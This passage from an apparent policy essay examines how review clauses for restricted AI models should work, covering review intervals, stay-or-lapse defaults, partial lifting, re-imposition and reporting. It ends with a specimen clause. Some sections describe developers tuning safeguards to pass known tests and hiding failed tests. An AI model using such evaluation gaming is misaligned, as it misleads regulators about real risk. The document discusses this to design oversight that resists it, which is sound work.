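One body should impose a restriction and another should decide whether to lift it, because the officials who imposed it may not want to admit a mistake. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue for independent oversight of risk thresholds. They point out that food and drug companies aren't the only judges of their own products' safety. They also doubt that cross-industry bodies are independent, because these bodies get nearly all their funding from leading AI developers. A review panel should therefore not depend on developers for funding, though it will need their data.

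Requiring more signatures to lift a restriction can make the standard much stricter in practice, even if L stays the same in the law. Suppose three bodies must all agree before a restriction ends, and each wrongly refuses a safe model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, 49% of safe models stay restricted after the review. A drafter who wants more caution should lower L openly and leave the decision to one panel.

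An intelligence agency probably knows more than anyone else about the attackers, so it could give the panel estimates of their number and capabilities. It's less suitable as the final judge, because its reasons are often secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether it treats similar models alike.

### The first review date

Frequent reviews take up staff time, while infrequent ones leave safe models waiting. Let k be the cost of one review, expressed as the number of weeks of restriction that would do as much harm, and let W be the average number of weeks until the evidence justifies lifting. With a review every T weeks, there will be about W/T reviews before that point. The model then waits half an interval, on average, for the next one. The total cost is

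kW/T + T/2

which is smallest when

T = √(2kW)

If a review costs as much as one week of restriction and the evidence usually takes a year, the regulator should review the model about every 10 weeks. If a review costs four times as much, the interval doubles to 20 weeks. A 90-day interval is right when a review costs about as much as 11 days of restriction.

Some events should bring the review date forward, such as the repair of a safeguard or a rival's publication of the weights of an equally capable model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has something similar. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the code's "trigger points" for lighter tests, which depend on training compute, stage of development and user access. Developers should also be able to request an early review, but only with new evidence,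 or they will ask repeatedly.

### Stay or lapse: the dispute over the default

On the review date, the panel may find that the risk is below L, find that it is not, or be unable to tell. The clause has to specify what happens if the panel can't tell, and people disagree about this more than about any other part of the clause.

Newman and colleagues would probably keep the restriction. They write about whether to release a model in the first place, but their reasons apply equally to lifting. They want thresholds with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty, and warn that safeguards are "often not sufficiently robust to be the sole line of defense". The best argument for their side is that a safe model restricted for three more months can still be released afterwards, while an attack with a dangerous one may be irreversible. The developer also has the model, the records and the money for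 testing, so it should bear the consequences if the evidence is missing. The AI Act likewise puts the burden of proof on providers of models that reach its threshold for high-impact capabilities. They may argue that a model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but the Commission "shall reject" the argument if they can't demonstrate this.

Adam Thierer takes the opposite view. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should be free to experiment with new technology by default unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. The White House has applied a similar view to AI. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, it denied that it was overseeing models and said that such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The best argument for letting a restriction lapse is that nobody can prove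 that a model is harmless. A restricted model also produces little evidence about its safety, and an agency that loses nothing by waiting has no reason to look for more unless the restriction has an end date that forces it to.

Both sides have good objections. If restrictions lapse at the review deadline, a developer can escape them by handing over its data late, and a slow test has the same effect as a successful one. If restrictions stay in place, a regulator can prolong them by repeatedly asking for one more test. A threshold for lifting partly addresses the second problem, because the developer has to show only that the risk is below L, not that it is zero.

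A calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a regulator has restricted 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. As before, restricting a safe model for a year causes a loss of 1, and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted for a year causes a loss of 99. She reviews every model each quarter, including those whose restrictions have lapsed. The table shows the losses after the first review date.

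| Default | Chance that a review settles the question | Who is on the wrong side | Average time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 40% | 95 safe models, restricted | 4.5 months | 36 |
| Lapse | 40% | 5 dangerous models, open | 4.5 months | 186 |
| Stay | 10% | 95 safe models, restricted | 27 months | 214 |

If both defaults produce the same evidence, keeping restrictions leads to about a fifth as much loss as letting them lapse. Keeping them remains the better default as long as more than 1% of the restricted models are dangerous. But if it removes the pressure to test, so that only one review in ten reaches a conclusion, it leads to more loss than letting them lapse.

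Thierer's side is therefore right about the danger of idle regulators, even if its remedy is too risky for models that could help kill thousands of people. It is better to keep the restriction and add the duty from Article 5.7. After an inconclusive review, the panel should have to name the test that would settle the question and get someone to run it before the next review. If the second review is also inconclusive, the panel should open the model to a small group of vetted users for a fixed time, since another quarter of full restriction probably wouldn't settle the question.

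Letting a restriction lapse is more reasonable when it imposes little burden and the harm it targets can be reversed. For example, if a filter blocks questions about a type of fraud that banks can refund, and nobody can show after six months that it prevents any of that fraud, the filter may as well expire.

### Lifting part of a restriction

If a clause mentions only "the restriction", the panel may have to either keep all of it or lift all of it. The Commerce Department was able to let listed US institutions use Mythos 5 before it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, and a panel should also be able to lift restrictions in part.

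The clause must, however, require the panel to compare L with the total expected deaths from all the functions it opens. Suppose that opening a model's cyber, chemistry and biology functions would each add 2 expected deaths a year, and L is 4. Each function alone is below L, but the three together come to 6. The panel could open one, but a second would bring the total up to L, so it would have to wait for better safeguards before opening another.

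### What brings a restriction back

The power the Commerce Department kept to re-impose its controls on Anthropic is too broad to copy. Article 75b, added by the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, has a narrower test. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the office's decision relied on "incomplete, incorrect or misleading information", or if there is "a material change in any of the facts on which the decision was based".

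This wording works only if the first decision lists the facts it relies on. For example, a panel might lift restrictions because it found that the classifiers fail in at most 6% of attacks and that every hospital stocks a certain treatment. If either finding stops being true, the panel knows it has to estimate the risk again.

Estimating the risk again doesn't always mean restricting the model again. Suppose the panel lifted a restriction at a risk of 3, and new jailbreaks have since raised the risk to 6. That is still below a U of 10, so the model stays unrestricted. But if the risk was already 6 at the time of the decision, and the panel estimated 3 only because the developer had left out some failed tests, the restriction should return, because the panel would not have lifted it had it known the true risk. Without this distinction, a developer could benefit from hiding bad results as long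 as the true risk was below U.

A broken commitment that doesn't affect the risk, such as a late report, calls for a fine instead. The AI Act allows fines for breaking binding commitments, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The regulator also has to hear about trouble quickly. Zhang and colleagues compare the reporting deadlines in several recent rules.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
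|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

A drafter could have these reports start the deadline for deciding whether to re-impose a restriction. A report shouldn't re-impose one automatically, because companies would then have a strong reason not to recognise incidents. The EU code addresses a similar worry by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A review clause can go further and treat concealing an incident as giving false information, so that hiding one is worse for the developer than reporting it.

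The regulator may also want a warning level between the two thresholds. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that uses "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that approaches a yellow line gets stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on development or release. Both lines apply to rising risk, so neither is a lifting threshold. With U at 10 and L at 4, the regulator could set a yellow line at 7 and require new tests of an unrestricted model there without restricting it.

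### What to publish

The EU publishes a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protections for trade secrets. The AI Office must also publish the main content of its decisions on commitments and the names of the companies. The US order keeps its tests of cyber ability classified and shares the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Keeping test questions secret is sensible because developers can easily train models for a published test. But if the threshold is secret too, other developers can't tell what standard their models have to meet.

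The panel should publish both thresholds, its estimate and range for each link in the chain, the date of the next review, and any dissent. It can leave out the attacks themselves.

An agency should publish its reasons for a restriction after imposing it, because advance notice gives attackers time to use the model. It can give seven days' notice before lifting a restriction, which would let other testers report that they still have a working jailbreak. OpenAI did not give this notice before it resumed training in October.

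### How review clauses fail

Some restrictions continue because nobody reviews them. Patients on the list that barred them from ever taking clozapine again had no way off it, and the list lasted until the FDA abolished it. An expiry date doesn't always prevent this. The Commission's power to change the high-risk list expires after five years, but it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewals can continue for decades. The simplest warning sign is the number of overdue reviews, which a public register would show. Another is a long run of renewals. If 30% of restrictions ought to end at each review, ten renewals in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If reviewers copy the previous year's reasons word for word, they probably haven't reconsidered the restriction.

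Pressure can affect the length of a review as well as its result. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days with a new model instead of 30. The industry was reportedly worried about product schedules and about being kept from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety tests. The paper says others have attributed opposition to the draft to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. The White House postponed the draft in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the draft "nearly identical" to the order that Trump signed, so if both accounts are right, the window was one of the few things that changed.

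Thirty days may be enough, since METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring took about three weeks, although a laboratory study with human volunteers would take much longer. The reported objections were about schedules and access, not about how long the tests need. An outsider can look for the same pattern in a decision to lift restrictions. It's suspicious if the risk estimate drops soon after a complaint without any new test, or if somebody raises L shortly before a review. Requiring changes to either threshold to wait until the next review would remove most of the temptation to adjust them, and would stop a developer from using a clause about competitors to change the standard partway through a review.

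Safeguards tuned to pass a test are harder to notice, because the results look like success. A developer that knows the test can train its classifiers on similar attacks until they pass, but the risk from other attacks may hardly change. The panel should therefore keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly. If a safeguard stops 99% of the attacks in the standard test but only 90% of new, equally difficult ones, the developer has probably fitted it to the test, and the panel should use the lower figure.

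A pattern across many decisions can also reveal tuning. If ten estimates fall within half a point of L, about half should be above it, and nine or more would fall below it by chance only about 1% of the time. Such a result would be a good reason to repeat those ten assessments with different testers, though it wouldn't show who adjusted the figures or whether they did so deliberately.

### A specimen clause

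The thresholds below are the invented ones from earlier sections, and a legislature would have to choose its own. The Agency and the Panel are separate bodies. The clause covers only hosted models, because nobody can re-impose a restriction on published weights.

> "Risk" means the deaths expected to result from one year's use of a model without the restriction. The Agency shall restrict a model if its risk exceeds 10. On reasonable suspicion, it may restrict a model for 14 days. The Panel shall review each restriction within 90 days, and every 90 days after that. It shall lift all or part of the restriction if the resulting risk is below 4. If the evidence is inconclusive, the restriction continues, and the Panel shall order the missing test. After two such reviews in a row, it shall admit vetted users for a 60-day trial. The Agency shall re-impose a lifted restriction within 24 hours if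 the risk exceeds 10, or if the Panel relied on materially false or incomplete information. The same review schedule and lifting threshold then apply. The Panel shall publish its estimates, reasons and dissents seven days before lifting a restriction, omitting details that would help an attacker.
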